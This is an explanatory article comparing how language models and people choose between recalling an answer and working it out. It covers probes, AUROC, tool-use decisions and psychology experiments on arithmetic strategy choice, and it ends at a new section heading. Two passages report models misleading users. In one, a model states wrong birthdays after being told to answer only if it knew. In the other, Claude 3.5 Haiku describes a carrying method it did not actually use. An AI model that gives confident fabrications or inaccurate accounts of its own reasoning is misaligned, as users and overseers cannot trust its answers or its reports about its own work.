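# How language models choose between recalling an answer and working it out

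## Recalling, calculating and looking up

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Like a person, a model can answer a question in more than one way. Recall means producing an answer that is already stored in a person's memory or in the model. Calculation means working out the answer in several steps, silently or in writing. A model with access to a calculator or a search engine can also look the answer up. Strategy choice means choosing among these methods for a particular question.

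Psychologists have studied strategy choice in people since the 1980s, often with arithmetic. Researchers now ask similar questions about language models, but it is not clear how far the human findings apply to them.

### Four questions

This section uses four example questions: 7 × 8, 47 × 86, the product of two numbers in the trillions, and the birth year of a village schoolteacher whose name appears on a single web page.

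Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56, but almost all of them have to work out 47 × 86: 47 × 80 is 3,760, 47 × 6 is 282, and the sum is 4,042. Remembering is much faster. In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, a study of how people choose between the two, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) allowed 1.4 seconds to begin a remembered answer and 20 seconds to begin a calculated one. The trillion-scale product takes 169 single-digit multiplications by hand, so it makes sense to use a calculator. No amount of arithmetic or reasoning will produce the birth year, so a person either knows it, looks it up, guesses or gives up.

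A model has almost certainly stored the answer to 7 × 8, which appears often in its training text. Whether it can answer 47 × 86 without written working depends on the model. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models bare multiplication problems and limited their output to ten tokens, too few for written working. Google's Gemma-4-E2B answered 40% of the problems correctly when both numbers had two digits and 2.6% when both had three. Larger models can solve harder problems. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) class 235 × 48 as an easy problem that most models can solve without a tool, and trillion-scale products as problems that a model is bound to get wrong without one.

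Writing out the steps lets a model solve harder calculations, just as it helps a person. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of 4 × 23, which breaks down into single-digit products, multiplications by ten and additions. A model that has learned only those operations can solve the problem by writing them out. Models still make mistakes with long numbers, even in addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on sums of numbers up to 100 digits long. As the numbers grew, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except the one that could run code. A calculator's result is exact by design, as *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, although the model must still send it the right calculation.

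A model has no procedure for working out the schoolteacher's birth year. Li (2026) explains in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that background knowledge may narrow a founding year to somewhere between 1500 and 2025, but picking out the right one still takes about nine bits of information, which the model has either stored or not. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise notes that no rule determines the year *The Shining* came out, so a model must learn it through repetition.

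A language model may answer a question even when it doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, numbers or pieces of either. Llama 3 models treat a number of up to three digits as one token, while Qwen models split it into single digits. The number 47 is therefore one token for a Llama 3 model and two for a Qwen model, so the two models may well multiply in different ways.

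The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process starts again. One trip through all the layers is called a pass.

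How the layers change the hidden states depends on the model's weights, also called parameters. These are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The weights also store facts. Li collects estimates that put the capacity of the weights at roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

That capacity is limited, and common facts get the larger share of it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. They summarise the results in a formula:

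quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training text), and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so quality starts near zero, climbs and levels off as the model or the literature grows. Across the 16 models in Smith and colleagues' main fit, size and topic together account for 60% of the variation. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there are such facts, as the birthday of the schoolteacher with a single web page would be, they expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

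A pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence before it produces the next token. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes input to the passes that follow. A result such as 3,760 then stays available until the model uses it. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought, or written reasoning.

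### Three choices under one name

Saying that a model "chose to calculate" can mean quite different things.

"Choice" may refer to what happens inside a single pass, which is not visible from outside. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorized the sentence with its ending, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. They found evidence that both routes operate side by side. "Choice" may therefore be too simple a description of what happens within a pass, since several routes can contribute to the same token.

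The choice may also be whether the model answers at once or writes out its reasoning first. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for software developers, current Claude models decide this for each request. A simple factual question may get a direct reply, while a multistep mathematics problem leads to longer reasoning. Developers can also influence the choice through an "effort" setting. At the lowest level the model skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at the highest it always reasons. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that models wrote out working even when the prompt requested only the answer. An experimenter who treats such replies as immediate answers will wrongly attribute the results of written reasoning to a single pass through the model.

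Finally, the phrase may refer to calling a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, and other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the conversation. By default, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model chooses at each turn whether to make such a request or respond directly.

One reply can combine these methods. A model multiplying 47 by 86 in writing will need 7 × 6, and it probably recalls 42 in a single pass. It may then send the final addition to a calculator. Evidence about one of these choices therefore does not settle another. For example, a model that writes ten lines of working for 47 × 86 may still have had 4,042 available before the first line.

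None of these uses of "choose" implies deliberation. Spehn and Reder (2000) argue in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing* that even people most often select a strategy unconsciously. Someone who sees 17 × 13 may decide in under a second, without noticing, that searching memory is not worthwhile, and go straight to calculating. For a model, "choose" means only that it produced the output by one route when another was possible.

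### Why the right answer is not enough

The number 56 looks the same whether a model recalled it or added up seven eights. The same is true of 4,042, because the training text may include that multiplication and its answer.

Wrong answers can be more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. When Qwen3.5-2B, one of the models Bolton and colleagues tested, got a product wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. They take this as a sign that the model tracks the approximate size of the result, which would be a form of calculation. But a model that recalled the answer to a neighbouring problem would also be close. For example, 47 × 85 is 3,995, about 1.2% below 4,042, the answer to 47 × 86. Researchers have to vary the question or look inside the model to tell recall from calculation.

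Whether a model recalls an answer or works it out matters most when the question is new, because a stored answer can't be applied to other questions of the same kind the way a procedure can. A model that has memorized the products on a test can score perfectly and then fail on one that wasn't included, such as 47 × 87, so anyone who relies on the score will overestimate how well the model multiplies.

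A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not describe the method it used, which limits how far the explanation can be trusted. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. When asked how, it described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had instead estimated the sum along one path while another worked out the last digit, using a memorized table of one-digit additions.

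Longer reasoning also costs more, since providers typically charge by the token. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) gives the example of a model that spends thousands of tokens before answering 2 + 3. The expense may be worth it for harder arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did poorly at multiplication until they could reason at length, and that they then used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. But when *Numeracy in Large Language Models* tested Google's Gemini, the highest thinking setting used 21.3 times as many tokens as the lowest and was less accurate on some tasks. Unnecessary tool calls also add fees and delay.

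### Calibration, AUROC, probes and interventions

Much of the research tests whether a score can show which questions a model can answer unaided. Either the model generates this score itself or researchers compute it from the model's hidden states. Researchers commonly grade such a score in one of two ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration may not help a model choose a strategy. A model that gets half of all questions right and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which questions need a calculator.

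AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score sorts questions. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose the positives are questions that need a tool, and the trillion-scale product scores 0.9 and the schoolteacher's birth year 0.6. The negatives are 47 × 86 at 0.7, the capital of France at 0.2 and 7 × 8 at 0.1. The score orders five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly but ranks 47 × 86 above the birth year, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect sorting gives 1. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the scores would stay the same.

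Scores of this kind often come from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. A typical probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but a simplified example might have only two, 2 and −1. With probe weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The sigmoid function σ converts this total into a probability of about 0.82.

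Sun and colleagues built probes to predict tool necessity, meaning whether a given model needs a tool to answer a question. They had six models answer questions without tools and labelled a tool as necessary wherever a model failed. They trained a separate probe for each model on its hidden states at the last token of the input, before the model began to answer. On 2,250 new questions, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96.

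A high AUROC shows only a correlation. Trillion-scale numbers are long, for example, so a probe could do well on arithmetic just by detecting how many digits the question contains. The model also may not use the information when it produces its answer. To test whether it does, researchers alter the hidden state and observe the output. For example, a model might call a calculator on 70 of 100 questions. If suppressing the pattern that the probe reads cuts the calls to 20, while an equally large random change leaves them near 70, the pattern helps cause the calls. If the number stays at 70 either way, the pattern is only correlated with the calls.

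For the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal activity that represents Texas and put in the activity that represents California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the two-step route to answer this question. It is harder to say how typical this is, because their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

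## How people choose between remembering and calculating

Children who are learning to add use several methods. Asked for 3 + 6, a child may remember the answer, count from one to nine, or start at 6 and count "7, 8, 9". Psychologists call the last method the min strategy, because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. For about fifteen years, many psychologists believed that first and second graders always added this way, because the time children took to answer rose in a straight line with the smaller number.

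Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, reports that children who explained how they had solved each addition problem described five methods, and most used at least three. They reported the min strategy, counting up from the larger number, on only 36% of problems. On those problems the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in answer times. It never accounted for as much as 40% when children reported another method, so the times supported their reports. Earlier studies had wrongly concluded that children always used the min strategy, because answer times averaged over different methods rose in a straight line with the smaller number.

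Two theories from the 1980s explain how a person ends up either remembering or calculating the answer to a particular problem. Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed that people first try to recall the answer, and calculate it if the memory is too weak. Gordon Logan proposed that people start remembering and calculating at the same time and give whichever answer arrives first.

### Siegler and Shrager's model

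Siegler and Shrager's 1984 model, which they ran as a computer simulation, links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong. For example, it links 5 + 3 to 8 but also to 6, 7 and 9. Each link has an associative strength. Siegler calls the strengths peaked when one answer holds most of the total and flat when several answers share it. In Siegler's peaked example, 2 + 1, the answer 3 holds 0.80 of a total of 1.00.

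The simulation draws an answer at random, with a probability proportional to the answer's strength. It then compares that strength with the confidence criterion, the threshold that a remembered answer must pass before the child states it. If the answer is too weak, the simulation draws again. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) notes that the 1984 model also limits the number of tries. Once the simulation reaches that limit, it stops trying to recall an answer and uses another strategy, such as counting.

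An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a child's memory for 7 × 8 gives 56 a strength of 0.60, while 54, 48 and 63 share the other 0.40. The criterion is 0.5, and the child makes at most two tries. The first try produces 56 with probability 0.60, and the child says it because 0.60 is above the criterion. Otherwise the first try produces a wrong answer, which the child rejects as too weak, and the second try again has a 0.60 chance of producing 56. The chance of recalling the answer is therefore

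0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84

In the remaining 16% of cases the child adds up seven eights.

For 8 × 9, the same child's memory is spread more evenly across answers. The right answer, 72, has a strength of 0.35, 63 and 81 have 0.25 each, and 64 has 0.15. None reaches 0.5, so both tries at recall always fail and the child always calculates, even when 72 comes to mind.

A different criterion would change the child's behaviour but not their memory. With a criterion of 0.1, the child would state the first answer that came to mind for 8 × 9 and be wrong 65% of the time. At 0.7, the child would calculate 7 × 8 every time.

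In this model, the child calculates when recall fails, without first having to judge whether memory holds the answer. Other researchers disagree and think that familiarity with the question guides the choice.

### How practice changes the choice

The simulation learns by strengthening the link between a problem and an answer each time it gives that answer, whether the answer is right or wrong and whichever method produced it. When Siegler ran a multiplication version, it got 8 × 9 wrong on 8 of its first 10 attempts. By the end of the learning phase, it gave the right answer 99% of the time. Repeated addition had produced 72 more often than any other answer, so the link between 8 × 9 and 72 gradually became the strongest. Children who calculate more accurately can therefore start relying on memory sooner.

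Mistakes also carry over from calculation into memory. A child who works out 8 × 4 by adding up fours may add seven or nine of them and get 28 or 36. Siegler notes that these are also the most common kinds of error when children recall answers.

The 1984 model always tries recall first, but in the version Siegler described in 1988, recall competes with the other strategies from the start. Each strategy has a strength that reflects how quickly and accurately it has worked, both on the current problem and on problems in general. If the strengths were 6 for recall, 3 for the min strategy and 1 for counting from one, the simulation would begin with recall 60% of the time. If the recalled answer failed the confidence criterion, the simulation would choose a strategy again. For a new problem, the strengths reflect only how well each strategy has worked on problems in general.

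This explains why children match strategies to problems fairly well without explicit planning. For 9 + 1, the min strategy takes one count, while counting from one takes ten. For 5 + 5, it takes five counts instead of ten, but young children find it harder to count on from 5 than to count from 1. Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 and count from one more often on 5 + 5, and the simulation develops the same pattern.

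Siegler and Christopher Shipley developed this approach in the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model (ASCM) of 1995. A model of this kind would rarely select a strategy with no track record, so the 1988 version already gave new strategies temporary "novelty points" that fade as evidence about them builds up. It could not invent strategies, however. Shrager and Siegler's Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation (SCADS) of 1998 added that ability. As a familiar method becomes routine, it takes less attention, which frees attention for finding shortcuts.

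Siegler and Eric Jenkins had given nine 4- and 5-year-olds who did not know the min strategy seven problems a day for about 30 sessions, and seven of the children discovered it. Problems such as 24 + 3, which are very laborious to count from one, helped most. Within two sessions after these problems were introduced, children's use of the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted. Some children did not realize they were doing anything new, and said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

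### Logan's race

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains the shift from calculation to recall without a confidence criterion. Each time a person deals with a problem, memory stores a separate record of it, called an instance. When the person attends to the problem again, retrieval of these instances starts automatically, and calculation starts as well. The instances race against each other and against the calculation, and the first to finish determines the answer.

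Practice favours memory because it adds instances that could be retrieved before the calculation finishes. Suppose that the calculation always takes the same time and that each instance has a 20% chance of being retrieved first. With *n* independent instances, the chance that at least one is retrieved before the calculation finishes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This chance rises from 20% with one instance to 67% with five and 89% with ten, even though neither the calculation nor the retrieval of any single instance has become faster.

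Logan simulated the race between calculation and retrieval with times that varied at random. Calculation took 350, 400 or 450 milliseconds on average, and retrieving a single instance took 400 or 500. Averaged over all conditions, calculation won 21% of the races by the 16th presentation of a problem and 16% by the 32nd.

The theory also predicts how fast people should improve. In many skills, response time follows a power function of practice:

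RT = *a* + *bN*⁻ᶜ

Here RT is the response time, *N* is the number of practice trials, *a* is the fastest time a person can reach, *b* is how much time practice can save and *c* is the rate of learning. Response time drops steeply at first and then levels off. Logan showed mathematically that the retrieval time of the fastest of *N* instances follows this curve. His theory also predicts that the spread of response times shrinks at the same rate *c* as the average, which no other theory of skill learning predicted at the time.

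If Logan is right, the mind doesn't have to choose a strategy before it starts on a problem. He still allowed for some choice, since a person may decide whether to use a remembered answer and may eventually stop calculating altogether. He presented the race between memory and calculation as the simplest way to model that choice.

### Pauses before counting

In 1997, Rickard tested the idea that calculation and recall race each other by having people practise made-up arithmetic. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they relied entirely on memory. Neither their response times nor the spread of those times followed a power function overall, but both did when Rickard analysed calculation and recall separately. This pattern suggests that people switch between a slow method and a fast one. Halfway through practice, slow calculations and quick recalls alternate, so the times vary more than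 at the start, whereas in a race the spread should shrink steadily.

Response times show only when a person finished. Bajic and Rickard (2011), in *Toward a generalized theory of the shift to retrieval*, describe an experiment they published in 2009 that also showed what people did before they answered. A two-digit number such as 21 appeared on a screen. Participants counted up from it silently until the computer told them to stop, and they pressed the space bar at each count, which recorded the time of each step. They then said the number they had reached, for example 32 after 11 counts. The same numbers came up repeatedly with the same answers, so participants gradually learned to say "32" as soon as they saw 21.

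If recall and counting run side by side, people should already be counting when a remembered answer arrives. To work out how often this should happen, Bajic and Rickard measured how long each participant took to reach each count in the first round, before memory could interfere. Someone who needed 1,200 milliseconds for four counts and 1,400 for five should have completed four counts if they recalled the answer after 1,300. Across the first five times a participant recalled each answer, the side-by-side account predicted at least one completed count on about 86% of trials, but participants had completed one on only about 10%.

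In the trials just before they first recalled the answer, participants still counted, but they took longer and longer to start. The slowdown peaked at more than 800 milliseconds on the last of these trials. Once they had started, they counted at their usual speed. Bajic and Rickard conclude that participants were searching their memory during the pause, and began counting only when they found nothing or did not trust what they had found.

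This is what we would expect from Siegler and Shrager's model, in which people calculate after recall fails. But the experiment does not show which kind of failure caused the pauses. A participant who recalled nothing would pause just as long as one who thought of 32 but doubted it, and the confidence criterion matters only for the second.

Rickard's own explanation is that people can retrieve only one thing from memory at a time. Counting also uses memory, because people recall each number from the one before it. Similarly, someone working out 47 × 86 would have to recall products such as 7 × 6 and 8 × 4, and could not try to recall the answer, 4,042, at the same time.

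Bajic and Rickard then tried tasks that need almost no memory. In one, participants tapped the space bar until the answer appeared on the screen, but could say it sooner if they remembered it. Bajic and Rickard encouraged them to do both at once by falsely telling them that many people had done well that way. Participants still delayed the first tap as they came closer to recalling the answer, by 340 milliseconds over the last five trials, which rules out a simple race even in this task. But they tapped during many more of the successful recalls than in the earlier tasks. On those trials, the first tap came 745 milliseconds late and the next three only about 55 to 70 milliseconds late each. A second experiment, with mouse clicks instead of taps, gave similar results.

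Trying to remember seems to delay the start of another method, but the two can then overlap if the other method makes little use of memory. Neither theory from the 1980s predicts this. For mental arithmetic, where every step draws on memory, the evidence suggests that people use one method at a time.

People sometimes go back to calculating an answer after they have first recalled it. In the 2009 experiment, participants counted all the way on 17% of the four trials that followed their first recall. In the later experiments, they did so on between 25% and 27% of those trials. A model in which recall depends partly on a random draw can produce these returns to counting.

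### Choice and no-choice experiments

It is hard to measure how well each method works when people choose freely, because they tend to recall the answers to easy problems and calculate the hard ones. This makes recall look faster and more accurate than it would if both methods were used on the same problems. Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and younger adults' strategy choices in multiplication*, avoid this bias with the choice/no-choice method. Participants choose freely among strategies in one condition and must use a given strategy on every problem in the others. Researchers can then measure each person's speed and accuracy with each strategy in the forced conditions, and check whether the person's free choices fit those results.

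Tiberghien, Notebaert and colleagues (2017), in *Reactive and Proactive Control in Arithmetical Strategy Selection*, applied the method to a counting task. Participants saw a grid of 49 squares and had to say how many were coloured. If 40 were coloured, they could count all 40, or count the 9 empty ones and subtract from 49. They pointed at the squares as they counted, so the experimenter could see which method they used. Researchers can use the forced trials to estimate the number of coloured squares at which subtraction becomes the better method for each person. They can then compare that number with the one at which the person switches when free to choose.

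Among the 45 students in the study, those who switched closer to the best point tended to do better on separate tests of reactive control, the ability to adjust after seeing what a situation requires. The study found no such relationship for skill at preparing in advance. These results fit the idea that people choose strategies in response to each question, but a correlation among 45 students is modest evidence.

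In arithmetic, the method can separate people who cannot remember an answer from people who prefer not to rely on memory. For example, two students might each recall 60 answers out of 100 when free to choose how to answer, so those trials alone would not distinguish them. When told to answer everything from memory, one might get 95 right and the other 62.

*Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* (2006) reports two experiments with undergraduates, who fell into three groups. "Good retrievers" could recall almost all the answers and did so. "Not-so-good retrievers" recalled fewer correct answers than the others, whether or not they could choose to calculate instead. "Perfectionists" recalled many more answers when they had to than when they could choose, which means they had calculated answers that they could have remembered.

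A strict confidence criterion would explain the perfectionists. If the right answer has a strength of 0.90 and a person's criterion is 0.95, the person will always calculate when free to do so, but will be right 90% of the time when forced to give the first answer that comes to mind. The three groups took equally long to retrieve answers from memory, so slow memory does not explain why perfectionists avoid using it. However, the criterion is an inference from what people did in the experiments, and perfectionists might also calculate out of habit or because they enjoy it.

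Researchers can also estimate which strategies people use from ordinary trials, without forcing them to use a particular one. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits*, a study of children with dyscalculia (a lasting difficulty with arithmetic), uses a statistical model to estimate, from a child's accuracy and response times, the probability that the child counted, recalled the answer or broke up the numbers on each problem. It then estimates how strongly each child tends to use recall and how well that child's use of recall suits the problems.

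All of these methods have trouble with mental arithmetic because nobody can observe it directly. An experimenter can tell someone to recall the answer to 3 + 2 but can't check whether the person counted instead. If counting can be as fast as recall, response times can't reliably distinguish the two either.

### Do adults recall small sums or count them?

Most psychologists assume that adults remember the answers to sums such as 3 + 2. But adults take slightly longer over larger sums, even very easy ones. In 1972 Groen and Parkman found that first graders needed about 410 milliseconds more for each increase of one in the smaller number, which suggests that they were counting. For adults the increase was 20 milliseconds, which Groen and Parkman thought was much too fast for counting. They suggested that adults almost always recall the answer and count only on the roughly 5% of trials where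 recall fails. If adults count as slowly as the first graders on those trials, the average increase would be about 20 milliseconds, which is 5% of 410.

Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, reopened the question of whether adults remember or calculate the answers to small sums. They analysed how long 92 adults took to add two numbers from 1 to 4. When the two numbers differed, response time rose by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the total. They proposed that adults count, but so quickly that they don't notice and believe they have remembered the answer.

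Uittenhove and colleagues then tested 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. They concentrated on 51 people who said they recalled nearly all the answers to small sums. When the two numbers were different and no larger than 4, these people took 46 milliseconds longer for each unit added to the total. For other sums with totals between 7 and 10, excluding doubles such as 4 + 4 and sums with a 1, their times did not rise with the total. Uittenhove and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of attention, which can hold about four items at once. To solve 3 + 2, a person would move three steps along a mental number list and then two more, within a fraction of a second. Numbers above 4 would be too large to handle this way.

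Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed the published results and came to the opposite conclusion. If people count up both numbers, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long, but the same frequent recallers were 48 milliseconds faster on 1 + 4. Chen and Campbell also found no break at the number 4. When they excluded sums with a 1, response times rose in an almost perfectly straight line for totals from 5 to 8, which include 2 + 6 and 3 + 5.

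They also questioned the choice of participants. Uittenhove and colleagues asked people about their strategies only after six rounds of practice with every sum. Someone who counted deliberately in the early rounds could have learned the answers by then and truthfully reported recalling them. A few slow counts among many fast recalls would be enough to make response times rise with the size of the sum.

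Recall alone could also produce the rise. In Campbell's 1995 model, similar sums compete in memory, and the competition gets stronger as the answers get larger. The model's predictions for the 12 sums in dispute correlated at 0.964 with the times people took. However, it did not reproduce the general speed advantage of sums with a 1, which Chen and Campbell cite as evidence against counting.

In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied that the break at 4 disappears only if one ignores sums that total 9 or 10. Chen and Campbell had argued that people know pairs that make 10 especially well, and that pairs that make 9 might benefit from being close to them. Thevenot and Barrouillet asked why pairs that make 11 don't benefit too. They added that Campbell's model predicts slower responses for all larger sums, but response times for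 totals from 7 to 10 stayed flat even without the pairs that make 10.

Practice provides evidence that does not depend on where anyone draws the line. People who practise a procedure should get faster at new problems that use the same procedure. Chen and Campbell review several experiments in which practice on some sums, such as 4 + 3, did not speed up others, such as 3 + 2. Practice did carry over when people added zero, which they can do by a rule, and when they counted through the alphabet to solve problems such as B + 5 = G. Adults also got faster at adding 1 when the same problem came up a second time, which suggests that they were not already as fast at small sums as they could be. These results are the strongest evidence for recall, and Thevenot and Barrouillet's reply does not address them. In *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, Baroody nevertheless argues that the case for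 recall is not clear-cut.

Later studies of children offer evidence for both counting and recall. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* looked at the intraparietal sulcus, a part of the brain that helps process numbers. With age, its activity came to depend more strongly on the size of the sum, but only for numbers up to 4, as the counting theory predicts. Andras and Macizo (2025), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, timed 61 first and sixth graders. In both grades, larger sums of two different numbers took longer. They argue that this favours recall, because the counting theory predicts that children will handle very small sums differently from slightly larger ones.

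The answer could affect how schools teach addition. Université Grenoble Alpes' *MA+3* (2025), which describes a research project on the subject, points out that if skilled adults add by counting quickly, children might gain more from practising this than from memorising sums. The project uses adults who learn to add with letters, as in C + 3 = F, because researchers can't easily follow children through years of learning.

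*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) simulates this kind of learning with a rule that differs from both Siegler's and Logan's. For each problem, the model estimates how long counting and recall would take and uses those estimates to choose between them. Counting also speeds up with practice, as in the counting theory. The model matched adults who had practised letter sums for three weeks and had memorised the larger problems before the smaller ones. This order makes sense if people choose by time, because recall saves more time when the count is long. At the end of training, people still used both methods, and their choice depended on the size of the problem and on which letters they had practised.

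## Why people's choice follows familiarity with the question

Siegler and Shrager's 1984 model and Logan's race model both assume that people start searching memory as soon as they read a problem. Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in the 1980s that people often decide beforehand whether a search is worthwhile. According to *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*, a summary of her work, the accepted view until then was that people search memory first and turn to computation or inference only as a "back-up".

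Reder thought that people make this decision using a feeling of knowing, a judgment that an answer is available, made before or without producing it. Psychologists had used the term since the 1960s for people's estimates of how likely they were to recognize an answer in a list after failing to recall it. Reder was interested in a faster judgment that comes before any search, like that of a game show contestant who presses the buzzer before thinking of the answer. In her 1987 experiments, people could say whether they knew the answer to a general-knowledge question much faster than they could start giving it.

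Reder also found that people took as long to answer a question directly as they did to declare a strategy first and then answer. Schunn and colleagues take this as a sign that people normally choose a strategy as part of answering, even when no experimenter asks them to.

### Choosing in 850 milliseconds

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic problems so they could control how often each person had seen each one. Few people know the answers to problems such as 23 × 27 by heart, but many of the problems came up repeatedly. Each time, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. They then had 20 seconds to begin answering if they had chosen to calculate, but only 1.4 seconds if they had chosen to retrieve, which was too little time to work the answer out. Correct answers from memory earned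 a large bonus, to discourage people from playing safe by calculating every time.

Participants could usually produce the answer from memory when they had chosen to retrieve it, and usually could not when they had chosen to calculate. That doesn't show whether they chose by familiarity or by remembering the answer, because a problem that someone has seen twenty times is more familiar and also more likely to have a remembered answer. Reder and Ritter therefore independently varied how often people saw the parts of a problem and how often they saw the whole problem. Exposure to the parts was a better predictor of the feeling of knowing than knowledge of the answer was.

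Some of the most informative problems were practised ones with the operator swapped. In Reder and Ritter's second experiment, half of the problems used multiplication and half used an invented operation called "sharp", written #. To work out 23 # 27, a person adds the tens digits (2 + 2 = 4), adds the ones digits (3 + 7 = 10), multiplies the two sums and triples the result, which gives 120. After practising 23 × 27 many times, a participant would see 23 # 27 for the first time. Participants chose to retrieve the answers to these new problems just as often as the answers to the practised ones.

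This result is hard to explain with Logan's race theory. Memory contains no stored answer to 23 # 27, so no recalled answer could compete with the calculation. Schunn and colleagues also point out that, under Logan's theory, participants could not have ignored the operator, because they start calculating at once and need to know which operation to carry out.

### Did people glimpse the wrong answer?

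A better defense of Siegler and Shrager is that someone who sees 23 # 27 may mistake it for 23 × 27 and begin to remember 621. People would then still be trying to recall first, and the feeling of knowing would come from starting to recall an answer, though to a different problem.

Schunn and colleagues designed their first experiment to test this possibility, which they call an "early read". The analysis covers 20 of the 25 students who took part, leaving out one who did not finish and four who chose to retrieve on fewer than 30 of the 252 trials. Each student saw 16 problems in random order, each of them 7, 14 or 28 times. They had to answer 12 of the problems every time. For the other four, on an average of five of every seven showings, the screen went blank as soon as the student had chosen a strategy, and the next problem followed. A problem of this kind could appear 28 times and receive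 only eight answers. People who rely on a glimpse of the answer should rarely choose to retrieve for such problems, whereas people who rely on familiarity should choose to retrieve more often as they see a problem more times, even if they have seldom answered it.

On average, participants took 600 to 650 milliseconds to choose, and they chose to retrieve on 34% of the multiplication problems and 39% of the sharp problems. Schunn and colleagues measured the accuracy of these choices with a statistic called gamma, which compares pairs of trials that differ both in the strategy chosen and in whether the person gave the right answer within 1.4 seconds. Gamma is 1 if people always chose to retrieve on the trial with the quick correct answer, and 0 if they did so in only half the pairs. The average was 0.82 for multiplication, which means they did so in about 91% of the pairs, and 0.87 for sharp.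 These figures may be somewhat too high, because a person who chose to calculate would reach for pencil and paper, and so would rarely answer within 1.4 seconds even if they could have remembered the answer.

When participants chose to retrieve, about a third of their answers were wrong, but the payment scheme made that risk worth taking. A correct answer from memory earned 50 points if given in time, while a correct calculated answer earned 5. Since participants got about 90% of their calculations right, calculating earned about 4.5 points on average, and trying to remember earned more whenever the chance of success was above 9%. Participants may therefore have chosen to retrieve more often because it was worth a try than because they thought they knew the answer.

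Two analyses address the early read. The first adds up the total time that a participant had spent on each problem. Once Schunn and colleagues controlled for this time, whether participants always or rarely answered a problem made no difference. This result is less decisive than it looks, because the total includes time spent calculating and studying answers. A calculation took more than seven seconds, while a trial that ended with the choice took well under one. Participants would therefore have done fairly similar amounts of work on the answers to problems with equal total times.

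The other analysis, which looked only at rarely answered problems, is better evidence. How often participants had seen a problem strongly predicted whether they would choose to retrieve. Having answered it more often did not make them more likely to choose retrieval, and if anything made them less likely. Seeing a problem without answering it also did not speed up later answers, though it should have if each exposure had strengthened their memory of the answer. Familiarity with the problem explains this pattern much more easily than a glimpse of the answer does.

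### The same problems a day later

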